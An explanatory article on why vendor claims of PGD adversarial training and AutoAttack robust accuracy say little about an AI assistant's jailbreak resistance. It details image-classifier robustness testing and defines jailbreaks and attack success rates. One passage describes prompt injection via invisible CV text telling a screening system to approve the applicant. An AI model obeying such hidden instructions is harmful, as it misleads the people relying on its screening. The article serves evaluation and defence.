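# PGD adversarial training and AutoAttack scores in vendor claims: what they show about jailbreak resistance

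## What robustness figures and jailbreaks are

Suppose a company selling an AI assistant claims, "Our assistant is hardened with PGD adversarial training and reaches 71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so it resists jailbreaks." The first half of the claim comes from research on adversarial robustness, which is how well a machine-learning model withstands inputs altered to make it fail. PGD (projected gradient descent) is an attack algorithm, and PGD adversarial training means training a model on inputs that the algorithm alters throughout training. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that researchers use to test the resulting model. Researchers built both for image classifiers, programs that label pictures. The second half of the claim concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a chat model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. The two fields measure different things on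 different kinds of system, so a buyer needs the vocabulary of both to judge whether the first half of the claim supports the second.

### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as a row of numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in much of the research, has ten labels, including cat, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The classifier is a mathematical function from those numbers to a label, and training adjusts the function until it labels many example pictures correctly.

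Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network labelled correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixel values that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network they studied, they found changes that a person could hardly see. In one display, a well-known network of the time labelled a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich", although each looked the same as its original. They named such pictures adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that someone changes on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, and the change is called the perturbation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives an example with two pictures of a panda that look the same to the eye, of which the network labels one correctly and the other wrongly.

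A deliberate search finds perturbations that do far more damage than random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added enough random noise to handwritten digits to make them barely readable, the classifier still got about half of them right. Perturbations roughly a sixteenth of that size, computed for that particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero. A vendor can therefore test a classifier on many blurred and grainy pictures without finding this weakness. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) also found that networks often give the wrong answer to such inputs with high confidence, so a classifier's confidence doesn't reliably reveal its errors.

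The 2013 work had forerunners. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the earliest known attacks of this type to 1988 and demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. They also credit Biggio and colleagues with finding the optimisation method independently in 2013. But the attacks on images were what attracted a research community, and its habits of measurement come from work on images.

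### Threat models, norms and radii

A robustness test needs a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. An attacker who may repaint the whole photograph can turn the panda into a bus, and then "bus" is the right answer. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, with what knowledge and in how many tries. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, adds the attacker's goal. For example, someone attacking a malware detector wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, and nobody may want a harmless program to be flagged as malicious.

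They argue that all this should be stated in advance because a claim of robustness has to be open to refutation. If a vendor calls a model "robust" without naming limits, either every failure counts against the claim, which makes it trivially false, or the vendor can dismiss any failure as outside what was meant. Stating the limits also protects the defender. If the defender claims that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size, measured in a certain way, defeating it with changes of another kind does not refute the claim, though a customer may reasonably care about those changes too.

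The two standard cases for an attacker's knowledge are white-box access, where the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, and black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call anything in between gray-box. Carlini and colleagues advise testing in the white-box setting, following the principle from cryptography that a defender should not rely on keeping the method of defence secret. A defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge should also survive one with less, but the reverse does not follow.

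"By how much" needs a ruler, and the rulers in this field are called norms. Write the perturbation as a list of numbers δ, one for each colour value in the picture, with brightness scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Two norms account for most published figures:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change anywhere in the picture: max |δᵢ|.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures: the square root of δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ².

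The radius, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation that the threat model allows under the chosen norm. For CIFAR-10, the usual l-infinity radius is 8/255. Image files commonly store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this radius lets the attacker raise or lower any value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once.

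An l2 radius instead limits the combined change across all values. At 0.5, the usual l2 radius for CIFAR-10, an attacker could shift a single value by half the full range or shift every value equally by a little over 2 steps. Shifting every value by 8 steps would require a radius of about 1.74, more than three times as large. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 adversarially trained classifiers, accordingly treats the l2 radius of 0.5 as the weaker of the two threats.

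Researchers chose these limits because they are precise enough to compute with, and do not expect real attackers to keep to them. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited" but defend its use. They argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, though passing is evidence of robustness only within these limits.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

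Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share of those same inputs it still gets right after a given attack has altered them within a given radius. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at the l-infinity radius of 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. The 98 models in that group average 87.49% and 53.44%. The best ordinary classifier, with no training against attacks, reaches 99.5% clean accuracy, so this sort of robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

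Robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, defines it as the percentage of points for which the attack could not find an adversarial example. Such an example may still exist, and a better attack within the same radius could find it and lower the figure, so any published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

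Robust accuracy depends just as much on the threat model, and a reader can't judge a figure without knowing its norm, radius and test set. The invented vendor's 71% would put a classifier within five points of the best model in Bunzel's comparison if it were measured on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity changes of 8/255. Against l2 changes of 0.5 on the same pictures, it would be below the 76.36% average of the 20 models in that group. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred labels, the average at 8/255 is only 32.12%.

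### Chat models, jailbreaks and safeguards

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Unlike a classifier, which picks from a fixed list, a chat model can write anything, including dangerous material such as help with a weapon or a fraud. Developers therefore also train the model to refuse certain requests.

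A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce content or help its developer meant it to refuse. The input may wrap the request in a role-play, disguise its wording, or use a cruder method. Unlike the altered panda, it doesn't have to resemble an unaltered original. Jailbreaking chat models became popular in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and users began sharing prompts that got around its refusals. Academic work followed, much of it by researchers who had spent the previous decade on images. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier problems as the well-defined ones, with a clear goal for the attacker and test-set accuracy as the measure.

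Customers usually buy more than the model. An input filter may check each message before the model receives it, an output filter may check the reply before the user sees it, and the provider may watch accounts for signs of misuse. Safeguards are all the measures against misuse of a deployed model, including its training to refuse. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes developers layering protections in this way so that one failure does less harm. A filter may still stop a jailbreak that defeats the model's training, so figures for the bare model and the finished product can differ a good deal. Layers help, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers still succeed at a high rate.

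Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of the NIST taxonomy, has proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt (explained for general readers in a news release, NIST 2026). Since some prompt will always get through, the defender's realistic aim is to make finding it take more resources than attackers have. The vendor's phrase "resists jailbreaks" can therefore only describe a degree of resistance, which the vendor needs to state as a number.

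Prompt injection is a different attack, in which somebody hides instructions in content that the model reads while working. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who uses invisible text in a CV to tell a screening system to approve it. Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, so a buyer should check which attack a vendor's figure covers.

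### Attack success rate

The usual measure of jailbreak resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the safeguards fail. Lower is better, unlike with robust accuracy. The rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts attempts or requests. If an attacker tries ten times on each request and succeeds exactly once, the rate is 10% of attempts and 100% of requests.

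Measuring robustness also requires deciding what counts as a failure. For a classifier, the test set contains the right labels, so a program can check the model's answers against them. For a chat model, a person or another model must judge whether each response is harmful, and Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. An attack success rate therefore always depends on who or what judged the responses.

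A jailbreak figure should be reported with the rate of unsafe responses to undisguised requests and the results for each model, as a recent example shows. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, put 264 harmful requests to eight models with publicly available weights, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Because models sometimes comply with harmful requests that nobody has disguised, the jailbreaks don't account for all of the second figure. Results also varied widely between models. The rate rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models but fell for three of the five larger ones.

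Maple and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker who controlled a single text message. They left out multi-message conversations, inputs containing images, and assistants that can use tools. A customer whose product involves any of these cannot estimate its risk from the 18.65% figure.

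## How to read a claim of PGD adversarial training

"Hardened with PGD adversarial training" describes how a developer trained a model, but doesn't measure how well the model withstood attack afterwards. Croce and Hein reported in 2020 that adversarial training was one of the few defences for image classifiers that nobody had defeated, and that the most robust models they tested used some version of it. A buyer still needs to know what the developer's training involved and which attack produced any accompanying score.

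### The min-max objective

Ordinary training works with a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right label a low probability. A training program feeds the model labelled pictures and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, so that the average loss falls. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed what goes into that average. For each picture, they took the loss on the worst version of it within the allowed radius:

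```
min over θ of  E [ max over δ of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]     where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
```

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ is the weights, L is the loss, δ is the perturbation, ε is the radius, and E is the average over all pictures. The goal is to find the weights that minimize the average loss when an attacker has already changed every picture in the most damaging way the radius allows.

The formula has a maximization problem inside a minimization problem. The inner problem is an attacker's task, which is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. Training alternates between the two. For each batch of pictures, the program attacks the current model and updates the weights on the attacked pictures, then attacks the updated model with the next batch.

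If a developer could solve the inner problem exactly, a low loss at the worst allowed perturbation would guarantee that no allowed perturbation can fool the model on that picture. An exact solution is usually infeasible for large networks, because the loss has many peaks within the radius and a search may stop at one that isn't the highest. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. They found many peaks of very similar height, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence is experimental, not a proof, so PGD adversarial training gives no guarantee even within the radius used in training.

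Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights on the worst-case pictures, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact inner search, and neither assumption holds here. The loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily in the team's experiments. The method also needs a large enough model. Some small networks that could learn the task from unaltered pictures gave every picture the same label when trained on attacked ones.

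### How PGD works

PGD is the usual way to carry out the inner search. Under the l-infinity norm, it goes like this:

1. Shift every colour value in the picture by a random amount within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each colour value, the gradient shows whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
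4. Return any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. This is the projection in "projected gradient descent".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so PGD is a white-box attack. As a formula, with α for the step size and P for the projection, each round is:

```
x_new = P( x_old + α · sign( gradient of L at x_old ) )
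```

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained classifiers using PGD with a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) and ten steps of 2/255 (about 0.008). For simplicity, this example assumes that the random start leaves one colour value at 0.500 and that the gradient always points upwards. The value moves to 0.508, 0.516, 0.524 and then 0.531, the edge of the allowed range. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, but the projection puts it back at 0.531, as it does after every later step. Without projection, ten steps would end at 0.578, a change two and a half times the radius. In a real attack, the gradient may change sign because the other 3,071 values are moving too, and the value then steps back down.

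A reader can calculate the furthest a PGD test can move any input value by multiplying the number of steps by the step size. At a radius of 8/255, the allowed range is 16/255 wide, so crossing it takes eight steps of 2/255. Ten steps of 0.5/255 could move a value at most 5/255 from its starting point, leaving much of the range out of reach.

### A training method, a weak test and a better test

Vendors tend to run together three claims that need separate evidence:

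- "We trained the model with PGD" is a claim about method, and results vary enormously. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the 2017 CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's team stands at 44.04% robust accuracy. An adversarially trained model with 300 million extra synthetic training images stands at 73.71%.
- "The model scores X% against PGD" is a measurement, but a weak one, because the tester chooses the settings and PGD may be the very attack that the model trained on.
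- "The model scores X% against stronger attacks" is better evidence, provided that the vendor names the attacks and that they differ in kind from PGD.

The 2017 model is a good example because so many people have attacked it. Its makers released it through *cifar10 challenge* (2017), a web page that invited researchers to attack the model at a radius of 8/255 and ranked the results. The accuracies below are all for this model. The first and last come from Croce and Hein, and the rest from the challenge page.

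| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.14% |
| One gradient step | 55.55% |
| PGD, 20 steps, alternative loss | 47.76% |
| PGD, 20 steps, standard loss | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, standard loss, 10 random restarts | 45.21% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% |

The 47.04% became the model's reported robust accuracy, and the 2020 retest with AutoAttack lowered it by three points to 44.04%, a difference of 300 of the 10,000 test pictures. That is a modest correction, and the conjecture about PGD has held up fairly well for this model. But a vendor that owned the model could correctly advertise either 55.55% or 44.04% as a robust accuracy at 8/255.

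### What a PGD score depends on

More steps give the attack longer to increase the model's loss. Restarts repeat the attack from new random points, and it counts as successful on an image if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues varied both on a model that classifies handwritten digits. With a single start, the model's accuracy was 93.2% against a 40-step attack and 91.8% against a 100-step attack. With 20 starts, the figures fell to 90.4% and 89.3%.

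Vendors who report any setting are likely to report the number of steps, which can mislead on its own. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 model's score only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts and got 52.9%, though some of that drop may come from using only 1,000 of the test images.

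Step size matters too. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step, the loss tends to level off after a few rounds, so hundreds more add little. They designed Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, as part of AutoAttack.

The loss function can cause a worse failure. PGD usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right label. When that probability is extremely close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to move in. A developer could cause this, even by accident, by multiplying the model's raw output scores by a large constant. The model would give the same answers and be just as easy to fool, but it would score far better against PGD.

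To check whether an attack uses enough steps, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number and confirming that the attack doesn't succeed more often. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they expect white-box attacks to settle within 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255, and they recommend testing once with at least ten random starting points. They note that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. By that standard, the common tests with 10 or 20 steps and a single start are light.

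Testing a model with the attack used in training inflates its score further. Training adjusts the weights to defeat one particular search, and that search can fail while others still find adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues warn that reusing the training attack is likely to overestimate robustness, even if it was the strongest known attack beforehand. Mądry and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network in their 2017 paper with seven PGD steps of 2/255, and it scored 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps of the same size. The effect was far larger when they trained on single-step attacks at this radius. Those networks withstood the single-step attack but had no robustness against PGD.

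A long list of attacks doesn't necessarily make an evaluation more thorough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) cautions that close relatives such as PGD, BIM and MIM are unlikely to give very different results, so a vendor that reports all three adds little to what one of them would show.

### TRADES, a variant of the objective

Some developers change the objective itself. The best-known variant is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived from an analysis of how the two goals conflict. It splits the objective into two terms:

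```
min over θ of  E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of  L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]
```

Here f(x) is the model's output for picture x. One term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The other is a penalty for any difference between the model's output on the unaltered picture and its output on the perturbed one, and a PGD search looks for the perturbation that makes this difference greatest. The developer chooses the weight β (the paper writes it as 1/λ) and so decides how much clean accuracy to give up. The effect on a fairly small CIFAR-10 network, under 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031, was large:

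| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Two vendors could both truthfully say that they used TRADES and deliver models 24 points apart.

With a larger network and β set to 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy against 20-step PGD. Raising the number of steps to 1,000 lowered the second figure only to 56.43%, but the 2020 retest with AutoAttack lowered it to 53.08%, because AutoAttack searches in other ways as well as for longer. In the original paper, the same model also scored more than 81% against two other attacks. Those attacks were weak against it, so a vendor who quoted one of these scores without naming the attack could make the model look nearly immune.

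Even the same training recipe can give different results from one run to the next. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. One model scored 24.41% against ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another scored 28.72% and 10.42%. A developer who chose the model with the better PGD score would have shipped the one with about half the AutoAttack score. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples exist. Gradient masking occurred in seven of ten runs at these settings, and in none of ten when they doubled the number of images per weight update. The risk of masking depends heavily on the settings, but a buyer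 can't detect masking from a PGD score.

### Robust overfitting and the cost of training

Adversarially trained networks can become less robust with longer training, whereas most modern networks improve or at least do no worse. When Rice and colleagues repeated the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy against ten-step PGD rose to 56.8% partway through training, then fell to 48.6% by the end. The loss on the attacked training pictures kept falling, so a developer who watched only the training figures would have seen only improvement. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and they found it on every dataset they tried, under both the l-infinity and l2 norms.

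The remedy is to keep a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from near the peak. This is called early stopping, and it accounted for much of what had looked like progress. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% on CIFAR-10 against the 20-step attack used in the TRADES paper, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, it fell to 49.4%.

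If a developer uses early stopping and picks the checkpoint that does best on the test pictures, the test is no longer independent, because it helped choose the model. Rice and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 1,000 training pictures and choosing the checkpoint on those. With a smaller network, that checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test set, while the checkpoint with the best test score reached 53.3%. The difference is small, so a vendor has little excuse for not doing the same.

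A robust accuracy figure therefore also applies only to the checkpoint that was tested. If the vendor trained the model further after the test, for instance on a customer's data, the old figure no longer describes the product. Continued adversarial training alone lowered the CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy by eight points, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to preserve robustness better.

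Each step of the inner search needs its own gradient computation, so with ten steps a single weight update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. A developer therefore has reason to use fewer steps, a smaller network or a shorter run, and can still call the result PGD adversarial training.

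Methods that use less compute aren't necessarily worse. RobustBench lists three entries that focus on fast adversarial training, with robust accuracies between 43.21% and 44.83%, about the same as the 2017 model, though the networks differ. A buyer should judge the measured result rather than the expense. But a vendor that really did spend ten times as much on training should be able to state how many steps it used.

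### Details to find beside the claim

A usable claim includes the details below. A missing detail doesn't prove that the model is weak, but it limits what the buyer can conclude.

| Detail | What follows if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The exact model and version, and its place in the product | The figure may belong to a research model or to one small component. |
| Test set and number of pictures | The buyer can't compare the score with any other, and a small sample may have flattered it. |
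| Norm and radius, in training and in testing | The score has no scale. A smaller test radius makes any model look better. |
| Clean accuracy of the same model | The vendor may have bought robustness with many more everyday errors. |
| Steps, step size, restarts and loss of the test attack | Assume a light test, and expect a stronger one to give a lower score. |
| A check with twice as many steps | The attack may have stopped before it finished searching. |
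| A result under a different kind of attack | The score may reflect only how well the model resists its own training attack. |
| How the developer chose the checkpoint and the training run | The score may be the best of many, or the test set may have helped to pick it. |
| Any training after the test | The product may no longer have the robustness that the vendor measured. |

The first row matters most for an AI assistant. Text has no pixel values to shift, so PGD training of a language model has to perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the model. This is a different procedure with its own evidence, and the CIFAR-10 scores above do not apply to it.

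Clean and robust accuracy should also come from the same model, and even researchers can get this wrong. Zhang and colleagues report 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy for the 2017 defence. They appear to have taken the clean figure from the defence's paper and the robust one from the challenge page, whose model has a clean accuracy of 87.14%. The mismatch is harmless here, but a vendor could hide a real loss of accuracy by pairing one model's clean accuracy with another's robust accuracy.

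Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence could satisfy every item on a checklist like this and still be completely ineffective. They consider releasing the code and the tested model one of the most useful safeguards, because outsiders can then look for mistakes. When Croce and Hein asked other researchers for their models, several didn't reply or couldn't supply them. Croce and Hein could retest the 2017 model because its makers had published the weights.

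## How to read an AutoAttack score

An AutoAttack score is a classifier's robust accuracy under a fixed suite of four attacks. A PGD score depends on settings the tester chooses, and Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to remove those choices. Researchers kept publishing defences that others later defeated, and even those who tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues sometimes got their evaluations wrong. Croce and Hein attributed this to the lack of a test that worked reliably without retuning for each defence.

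AutoAttack fixes everything except the model, the test images, the norm and the radius, so two testers who use the same four should get almost the same score. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran it on four models with four random seeds each, and the standard deviation of the scores stayed below 0.02 percentage points.

### The four attacks

Two of the four attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps to explore the allowed range quickly, then shrinks them to refine good points that large steps would overshoot. The initial step size is twice the radius, the full width of the range. In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last review raised the loss, or if neither the step size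 nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD that had the same number of steps. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 of 43 models.

The two Auto-PGD attacks differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, which gives the attack no direction when the model is extremely confident. The other uses the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein designed to avoid that problem. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier gives to each label before it converts them to probabilities. In its basic form, the loss is:

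```
DLR = − ( z_right − z_rival ) / ( z_1st − z_3rd )
```

Here z_right is the logit of the correct label, z_rival is the highest logit among the wrong labels, and z_1st and z_3rd are the highest and third-highest logits overall. The numerator is the correct label's lead. The attack is designed to raise the loss, which shrinks that lead. The loss turns positive once a wrong label is ahead.

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives a picture of a cat the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. If the developer multiplies every logit by 1,000, the loss is −2,000/4,000, which is still −0.5. Any positive multiplier cancels this way, and so does any constant added to all the logits. But the same multiplication would raise the probability of "cat" from 87% to almost exactly 100%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss would round to zero.

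This problem occurs in real models. On a CIFAR-10 classifier from Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Auto-PGD with cross-entropy only reduced accuracy from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, which replaces the rival with one chosen wrong label and slightly changes the denominator. AutoAttack tries the nine wrong labels with the highest logits, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10.

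The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the radius. It uses gradients of the logits to estimate where the boundary between two labels is. Croce and Hein included it partly because it had worked on some models with gradient masking.

Square Attack, the fourth attack, uses no gradients. It randomly changes square patches of the image, checks the model's output scores, and keeps the changes that bring the attack closer to success. A defence that only spoils the gradients doesn't stop it, although random search needs many more tries than a gradient-based attack.

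The budgets are the same for every model:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Budget per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Gradients | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | Gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | Gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Output scores only | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

A picture that survives all four attacks has withstood 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries. The suite runs each attack only on pictures the model still classifies correctly, so it finishes sooner on weak models. Croce and colleagues report 11.8 hours for a fairly robust CIFAR-10 model on one GPU. Computing time is therefore not a plausible reason for a vendor of an image classifier to report only a PGD score. AutoAttack can't run on a chat model without changes, because the attacks need pixel values and a fixed list of labels.

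### The worst-case count

AutoAttack counts a model as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. A CIFAR-10 classifier from Kim and Wang (2020), which Croce and Hein tested at a perturbation radius of 8/255, shows how much this rule matters. Its clean accuracy is 91.51%.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 56.64% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 35.93% |
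| FAB, targeted | 35.41% |
| Square Attack | 61.30% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 34.22% |
| Figure that Kim and Wang had reported | 57.23% |

The combined figure is lower than any single one because the attacks succeed on different pictures. The model classified 3,541 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly under FAB, but the other attacks made it misclassify 119 of those, leaving 3,422. Averaging the four results would give 47.32%, which has no useful meaning because a real attacker can use whichever method works.

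Kim and Wang's own figure was close to the result for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 23 points above the combined result. A buyer should therefore check that a vendor's "AutoAttack" score comes from the whole suite. Part of the suite would be enough on some models, but nobody can know in advance whether that will be true of a new defence. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a paper on cheaper adversarial training, reports that FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples on its models that the two Auto-PGD attacks had missed. On the 2017 model from Mądry's team, robust accuracy was 44.28% under the targeted DLR attack alone and 44.04% under the full suite.

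### What the 2020 retest found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same picture. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. In the worst case, a classifier of handwritten digits had a published robust accuracy of 64.25% but scored zero under AutoAttack.

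The median drop across the 49 was about 4 points, but about a quarter of the published figures were badly wrong, and readers could not tell which from the published numbers alone. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because several of the original papers tested only a subset of the pictures.

The one exception had a published figure 0.03 points below AutoAttack's. That figure came from the model's own developers, who used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more compute than AutoAttack. A careful tester can therefore match AutoAttack with PGD on some models, but few had tested that thoroughly.

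No single attack would have been a safe substitute for all four. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable. It found a lower accuracy than the published figure for 45 of the 49 models and was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four. The cross-entropy attack did so for only 21 models, and in one case it left a classifier from Pang and colleagues (2020) with 89.48% accuracy when the targeted DLR attack reduced it to zero.

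Croce and Hein also modified the suite to test nine classifiers with random components. All nine scored below their published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The AutoAttack paper calls the suite "the minimal test for any new defense", not the strongest possible attack, and the suite overestimates the robustness of a few defences. A low AutoAttack score is strong evidence that a classifier is weak, because the suite has found adversarial examples that fool it. A high score is weaker evidence that a classifier is robust, because it is only an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

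### RobustBench and its top scores

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is the easiest place to put an AutoAttack score in context. Its maintainers accept only certain kinds of model and run AutoAttack themselves on the models researchers submit. Each entry shows the model's clean accuracy, its AutoAttack accuracy and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved. The leaderboard ranks models by best known robust accuracy.

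In April 2026, the top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The model that Bunzel lists as the most robust scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranked second, because a stronger attack had lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%. An ordinary classifier, included for comparison, had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

The best listed model for each period shows how the field has advanced:

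| Published by the end of | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

More than half of the gain came in 2019. Much of the later progress came from extra training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 real ones, and the current leader also trained on 300 million synthetic ones. On CIFAR-100 at the same radius, the top entry on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%, so a CIFAR-10 score is not a reliable forecast for a product that distinguishes hundreds of kinds of objects.

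How much clean accuracy a robust model loses depends on which ordinary model it is compared with. The top CIFAR-10 model is only about one point below RobustBench's ordinary classifier, but nearly six below the best ordinary classifier of any design. Bunzel compared the robust models with ordinary networks of the same or similar design and found an average loss of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100. A vendor who reports a small loss of clean accuracy should name the model it used for comparison.

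### What a score of 73.7% means

The best listed classifier scores 73.71%, which means it gets 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong under attack. It gets 632 wrong without any attack, so the attacks turn 1,997 correct answers into wrong ones. A vendor could leave out those 632 pictures and say that the classifier resists attack on 78.7% of pictures. Both percentages describe the same result, so a buyer comparing two products needs to know which one each vendor used.

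The score is also an average over pictures, but an attacker can often choose the picture. Someone who attacks five randomly chosen test pictures has about a 78% chance of getting at least one wrong answer from this model. So whether 73.7% is good enough depends on whether one failure does serious harm and how many tries an attacker has.

Any such score also has a sampling error, because a different set of test pictures would give a slightly different result. For a score p, written as a fraction and measured on n randomly chosen pictures, the usual 95% margin is approximately:

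```
margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

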